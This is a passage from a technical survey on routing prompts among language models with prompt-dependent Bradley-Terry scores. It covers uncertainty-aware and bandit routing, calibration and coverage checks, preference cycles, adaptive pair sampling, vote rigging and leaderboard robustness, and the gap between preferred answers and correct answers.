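The largest gain came from a predictor that still performed worse than XGBoost after the change. Caution may not be the main reason for the gains, because results were about the same with the 5th, 10th, 20th and 30th percentiles. Much of the benefit could come from combining 100 refits. Comparing the 10th percentile with the average of the same refits would separate the two effects.

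If the router applied this method to Bradley-Terry scores, its choice could depend on which model is the reference, because the lower bounds on the scores do. On non-coding prompts, if B's score is fixed at zero, A's lower bound at 2.35 standard errors is −0.07, and the router picks B. If A's score is fixed at zero instead, B's lower bound is −0.87, and the router picks A. Using lower bounds on win rates against a fixed set of opponents would avoid this problem.

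Other routers do extra work on uncertain prompts. *CARGO* (2025) uses the top model if its predicted score is far enough ahead, and otherwise runs a second step to choose between the top two. The average gap between the top two was only 0.07, and the two-step router chose the better model more often than a one-step version. *RACER* (2026) selects a set of models instead of one, keeping the set small while limiting the risk that none of them can answer correctly.

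These approaches work only if the router can identify the prompts it is likely to route wrongly. *SeLMRoute* (2026) compared two warning signs on a measure of how well they rank routing errors, where lower is better. Uncertainty about the prompt's type scored 0.0901, better than the 0.0974 for the gap between the candidate models' predicted scores. But a router can classify a prompt confidently even when there is little evidence about how the models perform on prompts of that type.

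*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) derives a limit for the related problem of deciding which prompts should get an extra, costly judgement. If the budget covers a share b of prompts, the best rule can beat random selection by at most √(b(1 − b)) times the standard deviation of the predictable gains. In the paper's data, the available signals explained only about 3% of the variance in gains, so with a budget for 10% of prompts, the advantage is at most about 5% of the standard deviation of all gains.

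No study yet seems to have measured how much a Bradley-Terry router loses by ignoring uncertainty about ranks. Avelar Menendez and colleagues leave using rank uncertainty in routing to future work, and Markovic-Voronov and colleagues report results on benchmark scores. A direct test would compare three routing rules (fitted scores, shrunken scores and resolved leads only) on the same held-out votes and prices. The simultaneous intervals in *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (2026) cover an oracle, every fixed model and every router at once, so they would help avoid choosing a rule that came out ahead by chance.

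### Learning while routing

Trying uncertain models can help a router that collects new votes, because if it always uses A, it may never get the votes that would show B is better. Researchers study this trade-off as a contextual bandit problem. *Learning to Route LLMs from Bandit Feedback* (2025) describes a learner that, in each round, sees a context (here, the prompt), chooses an action and gets feedback only on that action. In a dueling bandit, the learner chooses two models, and the feedback is a vote between their answers.

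Thompson sampling, a common strategy, draws a set of scores at random from those that are still plausible and picks the model with the highest score in that draw. With A and B on non-coding prompts, it would pick A 97.7% of the time and B 2.3%. As more votes reduce the uncertainty, it picks the lower-ranked model less often.

*LLM Routing with Dueling Feedback* (Chiang, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) applies a version of this to routing. For each prompt, the algorithm makes two draws, and each draw selects a model. An extra "feel-good" term encourages exploration by favoring draws in which some model does much better than earlier choices. The paper measures failure by regret, which is the best model's score minus the average score of the two chosen models. If scores are linear in known features, total regret over T prompts grows roughly in proportion to √T, so the average regret per prompt shrinks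 toward zero.

The known features were the difficult part. With simple descriptions of the models built from a general-purpose embedding, regret kept rising at an almost constant rate. Chiang, Ishida and Sugiyama improved the results by fine-tuning a smaller embedding model and describing each language model by the categories in which it does well. However, they simulated the votes in their main test from the models' average results on seven benchmarks, and learning which model is best on each benchmark is much easier than learning from real users' votes on varied prompts.

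Lu, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Contextual Online Uncertainty-Aware Preference Learning for Human Feedback*, use the linear prompt-dependent Bradley-Terry model and explore in a simpler way:

1. For prompt number t in the first stage, compare two random models with probability 1/t^α. Otherwise, compare the model with the highest fitted score with a random opponent.
2. In the second stage, always compare the highest-scoring model with a random opponent.
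3. In both stages, refit the scores after each comparison.

With α = 1/4, the chance that the algorithm picks a fully random pair is 50% at the 16th prompt and 27% at the 200th. If the first stage is long enough, average regret shrinks roughly as 1/√T, so halving it takes about four times as many prompts. The theory also gives confidence intervals for each model's coefficients, even though earlier votes influence which models the algorithm compares next. In simulations, the coverage of the 95% intervals approached 95% as votes accumulated.

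The theorem assumes that every model is the best choice for a meaningful share of prompts. In the constructed example, Model C is never the best choice, so the guarantee wouldn't apply, although the algorithm might still work well.

Lu, Lee and colleagues compared their method with four alternatives in simulations with five or ten models. Exploring throughout gave the most accurate scores but higher regret after the first stage. Never exploring did badly on both measures. Two versions of a popular strategy that picks the model with the highest upper confidence bound also did worse. The bounds had similar widths for all models, so they did little to direct exploration toward neglected models.

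They found a similar pattern with five older language models on 100 anatomy questions from MMLU, using GPT-4 as the judge. That test ran for 5,000 rounds, so each question came up about 50 times, whereas a real router receives mostly new prompts.

The regret in this method also counts only the first model in each pair, so it leaves out part of the loss to users. Suppose the router has learned to pick A on non-coding prompts and compares it with B or C at random. Its regret is then zero, but it is 0.3 per prompt under the definition of Chiang, Ishida and Sugiyama, which counts both answers. A live router can reduce this loss by asking for comparisons on only some prompts, as Arena does with 10% of its one-model chats. At that rate, the average regret in the example falls from 0.3 to 0.03, but votes arrive a tenth as fast.

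## Testing the fitted model and keeping it current

Routers and rank sets both depend on fitted scores, so before using either, a developer should check that the scores predict new votes, that the intervals have the right coverage, and that the Bradley-Terry formula fits. Problems in how people cast the votes are harder to fix, because refitting the same votes does not remove them. A fitted model that passes every check still goes out of date as new language models appear and prompts change.

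### Does knowing the prompt improve predictions?

The easiest check is to compare the log-loss (the average of −ln P) of the prompt-dependent and global scores on votes that neither fit has used. If the prompt-dependent scores are no better, either the chosen features don't affect the ranking or the model has fitted noise. A much lower loss on the training votes than on the held-out ones suggests that it has fitted noise. The remedy is a stronger penalty, fewer features or more votes.

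Both models must predict the same outcomes for their log-losses to be comparable. Of the Arena votes that Chen and colleagues studied, 18.7% were ties and 17.0% were "both are bad", so a model that drops these votes predicts less than two-thirds of the votes that a model of all four outcomes predicts.

It helps to compare the two losses vote by vote. In the constructed example, the loss on votes between A and B averages about 0.036 lower with the true scores than with the global ones. This difference has a standard deviation of 0.26 across votes, so with 1,000 held-out votes its standard error is 0.008 and the improvement is clear. Detecting an improvement a tenth as large would take only about ten times as many votes, because the difference would also vary less from vote to vote.

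Prompt-to-Leaderboard (P2L) passes this check easily. Frick and colleagues report that it improved on the global leaderboard by several times as much as the global leaderboard improved on giving every outcome the same probability. However, their held-out votes covered only 34 well-used models out of 130, so the result may not apply to models with few votes.

A random split can also make a model look better than it is, because repeated prompts can end up on both sides. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined 197,217 prompts that Arena had sent to Cohere, the AI company where most of the team works. Removing duplicates cut the number by about a fifth, and 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January. Identical prompts should therefore go on the same side of the split, as should all votes from one conversation.

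*Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) used three kinds of held-out votes: a random fifth, all votes on certain pairs of models, and votes cast after the training period. The unseen pairs test whether log-odds add up along a chain of comparisons. The later votes are the best guide for a live router, because it always handles prompts that arrive after its training.

### Calibration by topic

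An accurate average prediction can hide errors that cancel out. In the constructed example, the global scores predict A's overall win rate against B almost exactly but are far off on both kinds of prompt.

We can find such errors by sorting the held-out votes by topic and comparing each model's predicted number of wins with its actual number. This has to be done separately for each model because every decisive vote has one winner and one loser, so the errors always cancel when added up over all models.

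When a linear model includes a coding tag and is fitted without a penalty, maximum likelihood makes each language model's predicted wins on the tagged training prompts equal its actual wins, so the fitted model automatically passes a test on those prompts. Testing on held-out votes avoids this problem. Groups of prompts that don't correspond to a single feature, such as those with all six coding tags, are especially informative. Grouping prompts by difficulty is also useful, since Scale AI found that the thinking versions of Claude beat the ordinary versions on difficult prompts but had little advantage on easier ones.

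If the model's predicted win rate for a group is clearly off, the usual remedy is to add a feature or an interaction between existing ones. With 400 votes in a group, the standard error of the observed win rate is 2.5 percentage points. Ten models and 20 topics make 200 comparisons, so about ten will be off by more than two standard errors by chance.

Predictions can also be too extreme or too cautious everywhere. A logistic regression of the votes on the predicted log-odds has a slope of 1 if they are neither, and a slope below 1 if they are too extreme. With a slope of 0.8, a model predicted to win 88.1% of votes actually wins 83.2%. Multiplying all scores by 0.8 corrects this. The rankings stay the same, but for a router with a budget, the predicted gain in win rate from spending more is smaller.

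### Coverage on simulated votes

The simulation test suggested earlier for rank sets works for any interval. It consists of drawing new votes from the fitted scores, refitting the model, and counting how often the new intervals contain the known values. With 1,000 repetitions, the measured coverage has a standard error of 0.7 percentage points, so a drop from 95% to 88% would be obvious.

The direction of the misses suggests the cause. If the intervals mostly miss on the same side, the estimates are biased, perhaps because of a penalty, and debiasing may help. If they miss equally often on both sides, the standard errors are probably too small. This can happen when a tag has few votes. In that case, merging it with a similar tag is a simple remedy.

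For a neural network, every repetition requires another training run. The smallest version of P2L, with 135 million parameters, could stand in for the larger ones, although its biases may differ from theirs. The simulation should also imitate how votes arise. If the site chooses pairs based on earlier results, the simulation should too, and simulated votes from the same conversation should be correlated.

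### When log-odds do not add up

Votes simulated from a Bradley-Terry model cannot reveal that the Bradley-Terry formula is wrong. That takes a separate test, based on loops of comparisons. Suppose A beats B 60% of the time, B beats C 60% of the time, and C beats A 60% of the time. This is a preference cycle. The log-odds are 0.41 for each pair and add up to 1.22 around the loop, but under Bradley-Terry they must add up to zero:

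(θ_A − θ_B) + (θ_B − θ_C) + (θ_C − θ_A) = 0.

With equal numbers of votes per pair, the best-fitting scores are all equal, as in the earlier example of a cycle.

*Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) shows that the ranking can go wrong even without a cycle. In a similar example, A beats both B and C 59.9% of the time, and B beats C 88.1% of the time. All three results agree with the order A, B, C, but the log-odds around the loop add up to 2.0. A Bradley-Terry fit with equal numbers of votes per pair puts B about 0.12 log-odds above A, because B's average win rate is 64.1% and A's is 59.9%.

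In real data, the sums around loops are never exactly zero because of sampling noise. Xing therefore compared 15,001 decisive Arena votes on 32 models with votes simulated from a fitted Bradley-Terry model. The part of the log-odds that no set of scores can reproduce made up 4.2% of their total squared size in the real votes, compared with an average of 2.5% in the simulations (p = 0.008).

The excess is real but small. After allowing for noise, the best Bradley-Terry fit loses about 0.0013 bits of information per vote. In the constructed example, ignoring the prompt loses about 0.05 bits per vote between A and B, or about 40 times as much. We also can't conclude from the excess that Bradley-Terry fails at individual prompts, because averaging over prompts or voters can create cycles by itself.

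Bakshi and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with 1.8 million Arena votes. More flexible models, including one that allows cycles, improved the held-out log-loss by at most 0.0002 out of about 1.05, and did worse than plain Bradley-Terry on unseen pairs. Cycles therefore seem to be weak in human votes on language models. Automated judges can also have inconsistent preferences. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) compares every model with every other before fitting Bradley-Terry scores, so the scores don't rely on a single common opponent.

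Bakshi and colleagues found a clearer problem with closely related models, where Bradley-Terry underestimates how often the stronger one wins. Llama 3 70B beat Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of their decisive votes, but their results against other models imply only 60.3%. Overall, the log-odds between versions of the same model were 1.37 times as large as Bradley-Terry predicts. The factor was 1.26 for different sizes in the same generation and 1.12 for other models from the same company. One explanation is that related models give similar answers, so voters judge them on the few details that differ. The pattern remained when the scores could vary across 20 prompt topics, so prompt-dependent scores may not remove it.

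Correcting for this barely changes the leaderboard, and no model moves by more than 8 points in the larger data set. But it matters to a developer who wants to know whether a new version beats the old one. The developer can fix this by collecting votes that compare the two versions directly. In simulations, about 260 direct votes gave the win rate with a typical error of 3 percentage points. Votes against other models left an error of 2.5 percentage points, however many there were.

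Strong cycles would undermine several methods described earlier. The model with the highest score would no longer have the best chance against every opponent, and the router with the best win rate might not have the best Bradley-Terry score. Indirect votes would bias the comparison between two models, and rank sets would describe an order that depends on which pairs people compare. Direct win rates and the average win rates that DMLRank estimates would still be valid.

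### Unequal numbers of votes per pair

Besides giving new models extra votes, Arena shows the best models more often to improve users' experience, as its 2025 reply to *The Leaderboard Illusion* explains. The choice of pairs also depends on earlier votes, as *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025) notes.

If the Bradley-Terry model is exactly right, uneven sampling affects only the precision of the scores. Otherwise, it can change the ranking. In the last example, B ranks above A when all pairs get the same number of votes. If people compare A with B twice as often as they compare either with C, A ranks first, although nobody's preferences have changed.

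Arena's inverse-probability weights remove this effect. *3D GameDev Arena* (2026), where people vote on browser games that AI agents built, also uses them. But the large weights on rarely shown pairs make the scores noisier.

*Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback*, from November 2026, reduces this noise with an automated judge. Its method, PP-Rank, has the judge predict votes on a large pool of prompts without human votes and also on the prompts that people did vote on. For a single win rate, if the pair always has the same chance of selection, the estimate is roughly

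human win rate + λ × (judge's average on the pool − judge's average on the voted prompts).

Suppose A wins 52% of the human votes, and the judge predicts 61% on those prompts and 60% on the pool. With λ = 1, the estimate is 51%. The judge overrates A by 9 points, but this error cancels because the estimate uses only the difference between the judge's two predictions. That difference is evidence that the voted prompts happened to favor A by about one point. The method chooses λ to minimize the variance, so a useless judge gets a λ near zero.

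For Bradley-Terry scores, PP-Rank applies the same correction to the equations that determine the fit, with inverse-probability weights on the human votes. It does not assume that the Bradley-Terry model is right. Instead, it makes these assumptions about the data:

- Prompts are independent draws from a fixed population, and people's preferences don't change.
- Every pair always has at least some minimum chance of selection.
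- The site's rule for choosing pairs settles down over time and does not use the current vote.
- No model wins every possible vote against another.

The main test used ten language models, 10,000 human votes simulated by a reward model, and 30,000 extra prompts that had only the judge's predictions. The table gives the lowest coverage, in percent, of the 90% intervals for the 45 score differences between pairs of models.

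| How the site chooses pairs | Votes only, unweighted | Votes only, weighted | Earlier judge-assisted method | PP-Rank |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mostly among the top five models | 40 | 88 | 0 | 88 |
| Mostly models with similar scores | 50 | 87 | 0 | 88 |
| Arena's 2024 rule | 88 | 88 | 86 | 87 |
| A variant of Arena's 2025 rule | 72 | 88 | 17 | 88 |

These are the lowest of 45 values, each measured over 1,000 runs, so we would expect about 88% if the true coverage were 90%. The unweighted methods fail badly except under the 2024 rule, which chooses pairs almost evenly.

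Compared with weighted votes alone, PP-Rank reduced the mean squared error by 30% to 36%. When the site concentrated on models that might still be first, it correctly identified the best model, with confidence, in 74% of runs instead of 52%. Such gains would be useful in practice because, in October 2026, the first-placed model on Arena's mathematics leaderboard had a rank set of 1 to 29.

A good judge can also save money by letting the site show expensive models less often. In another simulation, PP-Rank cut costs by 53% with a judge that knew the true win probability at every prompt, by 14% with a mediocre judge, and by almost nothing with a useless one. But because human votes are noisy, even a good judge can't replace them entirely. The paper proves that if a pair's chance of selection falls to zero, no estimate of its win rate can converge at the usual speed.

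PP-Rank mainly estimates a global ranking, although its theory also applies to coefficients that describe how preferences vary with the task. Nobody has yet tested its coverage on real human votes. It also assumes that preferences are fixed, which conflicts with the rising standards that Chen and colleagues found on Arena.

### Several votes from the same person

Ordinary standard errors are too small when one person casts several votes, just as they are when several votes come from one conversation. Suppose each person casts four votes whose prediction errors have a correlation of 0.2. The variance of an average is then 1.6 times as large as for independent votes, so the intervals should be 26% wider.

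The remedy is to resample users instead of votes. The analyst draws users at random with replacement, includes all the votes of each user drawn, refits the model, and repeats. If the data don't identify users, whole conversations are the next best unit. Resampling conversations accounts for the dependence between votes in the same conversation, but not between votes the same user casts in different conversations.

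How much this matters depends on the site. At Scale AI, which limits each person to one account, about 60% of participants had voted at most three times, and people with fewer than 20 votes cast 95.3% of all votes. Resampling users works well with that many light voters. If a handful of people cast most of the votes, the results will be erratic, and capping each person's votes may be better.

In Arena data up to 2024, Bakshi and colleagues found that the variance of results was 1.71 times what independent Bradley-Terry votes would produce. In a smaller release from 2025, it was 1.13 times. If repeat voting explained all of the excess in the earlier data, intervals there should be about 31% wider, but errors in the Bradley-Terry formula could also contribute. For their own estimates, resampling whole families of models gave wider intervals than resampling voters. Resampling families is appropriate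 when the claim is about model families in general.

### Careless votes, dishonest votes and fragile rankings

If 10% of voters choose at random, a model that should win 69.0% of votes wins 67.1%, and its lead in log-odds shrinks from 0.8 to 0.71. Careless votes that are spread evenly make models look more similar without changing their true order. But with a finite number of votes, close models can easily swap places. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes a case study by Zhao and colleagues in which replacing 10% of votes with random ones moved two models by up to five ranks.

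Dishonest votes can do more damage because they all push in the same direction. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* found that a few hundred manipulated votes among 1.7 million could significantly change the top ranks. Yangsibo Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025) showed that hiding the models' names offers limited protection, because an attacker can accurately identify which model wrote an answer. They recommend requiring logins, limiting how fast users can vote, and looking for suspicious patterns. Prompt-dependent scores may be easier to manipulate on a narrow topic, where there are fewer honest votes.

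Huang and colleagues also tested how many votes someone would have to remove to change the leader. Their method estimates each vote's effect on the gap between two models, removes the votes with the largest effects, and refits the scores exactly. It can miss some fragile rankings, but every reversal it finds is real. Checking about 50,000 votes takes less than three minutes on a laptop.

| Source of votes | Votes removed to change first place | Share of all votes |
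| --- | --- | --- |
| Chatbot Arena | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| Vision Arena | 28 of 29,845 | 0.09% |
| WebDev Arena | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench, expert voters | 92 of 3,355 | 2.74% |

In the two votes on Chatbot Arena, GPT-4-1106-preview unexpectedly lost to models ranked 43rd and 45th. Removing those votes moved it from second place to first, ahead of another version of GPT-4. Unexpected results have a large influence on the fit because it responds to prediction errors.

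A reversal from two votes mainly shows that the top two models were almost tied, which a rank set should also show. But even a statistically clear lead can depend on a small fraction of the votes. If A wins 5,200 of 10,000 votes against B, its win rate is four standard errors above 50%, yet removing 400 of its wins would leave the models tied. The confidence interval accounts for random variation in who voted, but not for the possibility that 4% of the votes are unreliable. Huang and colleagues found real leaderboards where the confidence intervals put one model alone in first place, but it lost that position after a small fraction of votes was removed.

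Developers should inspect the most influential votes, but deleting them because they change the winner would introduce a new bias. Setting the rules for excluding votes in advance is safer. Better prompts and judges may also make the rankings more robust. MT-bench, the most robust of the language-model leaderboards in the study, uses 80 carefully designed questions and expert voters.

### Private tests and the best of several versions

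Singh and colleagues found that some companies tested many unreleased models on Arena and published only the best result, which is another case of the winner's curse. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4.

The size of the effect is disputed. *The Leaderboard Illusion* gives two different results from its simulation, a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 versions and about 50 points from testing 20. Arena objected that these numbers depend on an arbitrary choice of how much the versions differ, and estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes. If 50 versions were equally good and each received 3,000 votes, chance alone would make the highest score about 14 points too high, so luck could plausibly explain a gain of the size Arena estimated. A larger gain requires versions that differ in how much voters like them, in which case the company has found a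 better model by that standard.

Singh and colleagues also submitted two identical copies of a model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models in between. As Arena pointed out, the two confidence intervals overlap, so the difference is ordinary noise. But a company that can publish the higher of the two scores still benefits from that noise.

New votes collected after a company chooses which model to release remove the bias from that choice. Arena announced that it will mark a released model's score "provisional" until the model has 2,000 new votes if the company tested more than ten models in parallel. An analyst with the raw data can go further and discard all votes from before the release.

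### Adding a new model

P2L has a fixed list of outputs, so adding a model means training a new output on votes. To avoid retraining the whole network, a developer could keep h(x), the network's description of the prompt, fixed and fit only the new output by logistic regression. But that output has thousands of parameters, and a new model may have only about 1,000 votes, so the fit needs a strong penalty. A reasonable choice would be a penalty that pulls the parameters toward those of the model's predecessor.

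UniRoute, the method in *Universal Model Routing for Efficient LLM Inference*, avoids the fixed list by describing each model through its results on a set of reference prompts. *Privacy-Preserving LLMs Routing* (2026) summarizes the simpler of its two versions:

1. Group the training prompts into K clusters using their embeddings, and assign each reference prompt to the nearest cluster.
2. Have every model answer the reference prompts, and record its average error in each cluster.
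3. For a new prompt, find the nearest cluster and choose the model with the lowest error plus λ times cost.

Suppose a new model, D, has error rates of 30% on the coding references and 20% on the others, while B's are 24% and 22%. An answer costs 0.2 cents from D and 1.0 cent from B, and λ is 5 percentage points per cent spent. On coding prompts, D's total is 30 + 5 × 0.2 = 31 and B's is 24 + 5 × 1.0 = 29, so the router picks B. On other prompts, the totals are 21 for D and 27 for B, so it picks D. Adding D requires no retraining, and the method worked with more than 30 models that were not used to train its router.

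The reference set must be large enough to distinguish the models. With 100 prompts per cluster, each error rate has a standard error of 4 to 5 points, so B's 6-point lead on coding is uncertain. The method also treats all prompts in a cluster alike, and it needs graded answers instead of votes. To predict preferences, a developer could have people or an automated judge compare each new answer with a fixed reference answer.

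*Pretrain Once, Route Anywhere* (2026) describes a router, RouteFM, that needs even less data for each new model. RouteFM is trained once on many sets of tasks and models, then kept fixed. On a benchmark with images that was not part of its training, it beat the best competing method by 2.23 quality points with only eight results for each candidate. Eight results alone are too few to measure a model's accuracy well, so most of the information must come from patterns the router learned from earlier models.

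### When the prompts change

The mix of languages in Arena's prompts has changed a lot. According to Singh and colleagues, English fell from over 80% of prompts in April 2023 to nearly 50% in January 2025, and Russian rose from 1% in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024.

Such shifts distort global scores when models leave the site, because the votes on those models come only from the older mix of prompts. By 2025, 205 of Arena's 243 public models had almost stopped appearing in battles, but Arena officially listed only 47 as retired. Singh and colleagues simulated the effect with four models and two tasks. Model B beat model D 90% of the time on the first task but only 20% on the second. Removing D when the traffic moved to the second task changed the ranking of the remaining models.

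Prompt-dependent scores reduce this problem by comparing votes on similar prompts, but they can't replace missing evidence. If D left before Russian prompts became common, its scores on Russian prompts depend on what the fitted model learned from other languages and other language models.

A simple way to detect changes is to test the model on each month's votes before training on them. If its advantage over a global fit shrinks, the prompt effects have probably changed, and retraining on recent votes should help. If only the mix of prompts has changed, the scores may still be accurate for each prompt. In that case, it is enough to recompute any averages over the new mix, or to reweight the votes as described for domain averages.

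### Preferred answers and correct answers

All these checks can succeed while the router sends people to models that give worse answers, because the votes measure what people prefer. Xing distinguishes two reasons for an almost even vote. The answers may be about equally good, or one may be much better in a way that is hard to notice. In the model, the log-odds of a vote are

η + βΔ,

where Δ is the difference in quality that a careful reader would find, β is how much attention the voter pays to it, and η covers habits such as favoring a familiar format.

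Suppose one program has a serious hidden bug, so that Δ = 2 in favor of the other. If β = 0.1 and η = 0, the better program wins only 55% of votes, the same as if the true difference were 0.2 and voters noticed all of it. Collecting more votes makes the 55% estimate more precise but doesn't distinguish the two cases. A router that treats the models as nearly equal may then choose the cheaper one and return the program with the bug.

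Training on votes can also improve a model's appeal without improving its knowledge. Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a model with different amounts of Arena data. ArenaHard uses an automated judge to evaluate responses to 500 difficult Arena prompts, and MMLU tests knowledge with multiple-choice questions.

| Share of Arena data in training | Wins against Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard | Correct on MMLU |
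| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

Arena replied that ArenaHard uses no human votes and does not represent the live site, so the experiment doesn't measure how much a model would gain on Arena. It does show that a model can do better on Arena's prompts without gaining factual knowledge. Some of the gain could also be real improvement at the kinds of tasks Arena users bring, which MMLU doesn't measure.

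A developer can check for this gap by running the candidate models on prompts with verifiable answers, such as programs with automatic tests, and comparing accuracy with the fitted scores on each topic. P2L was checked this way with LiveBench, and its router mostly avoided popular but less accurate models. Where votes and accuracy rank models differently, the router can exclude models below a minimum accuracy and use the votes to choose among the rest. For work without automatic tests, such as legal advice, experts would need to review a sample of answers, with enough time to find hidden mistakes.
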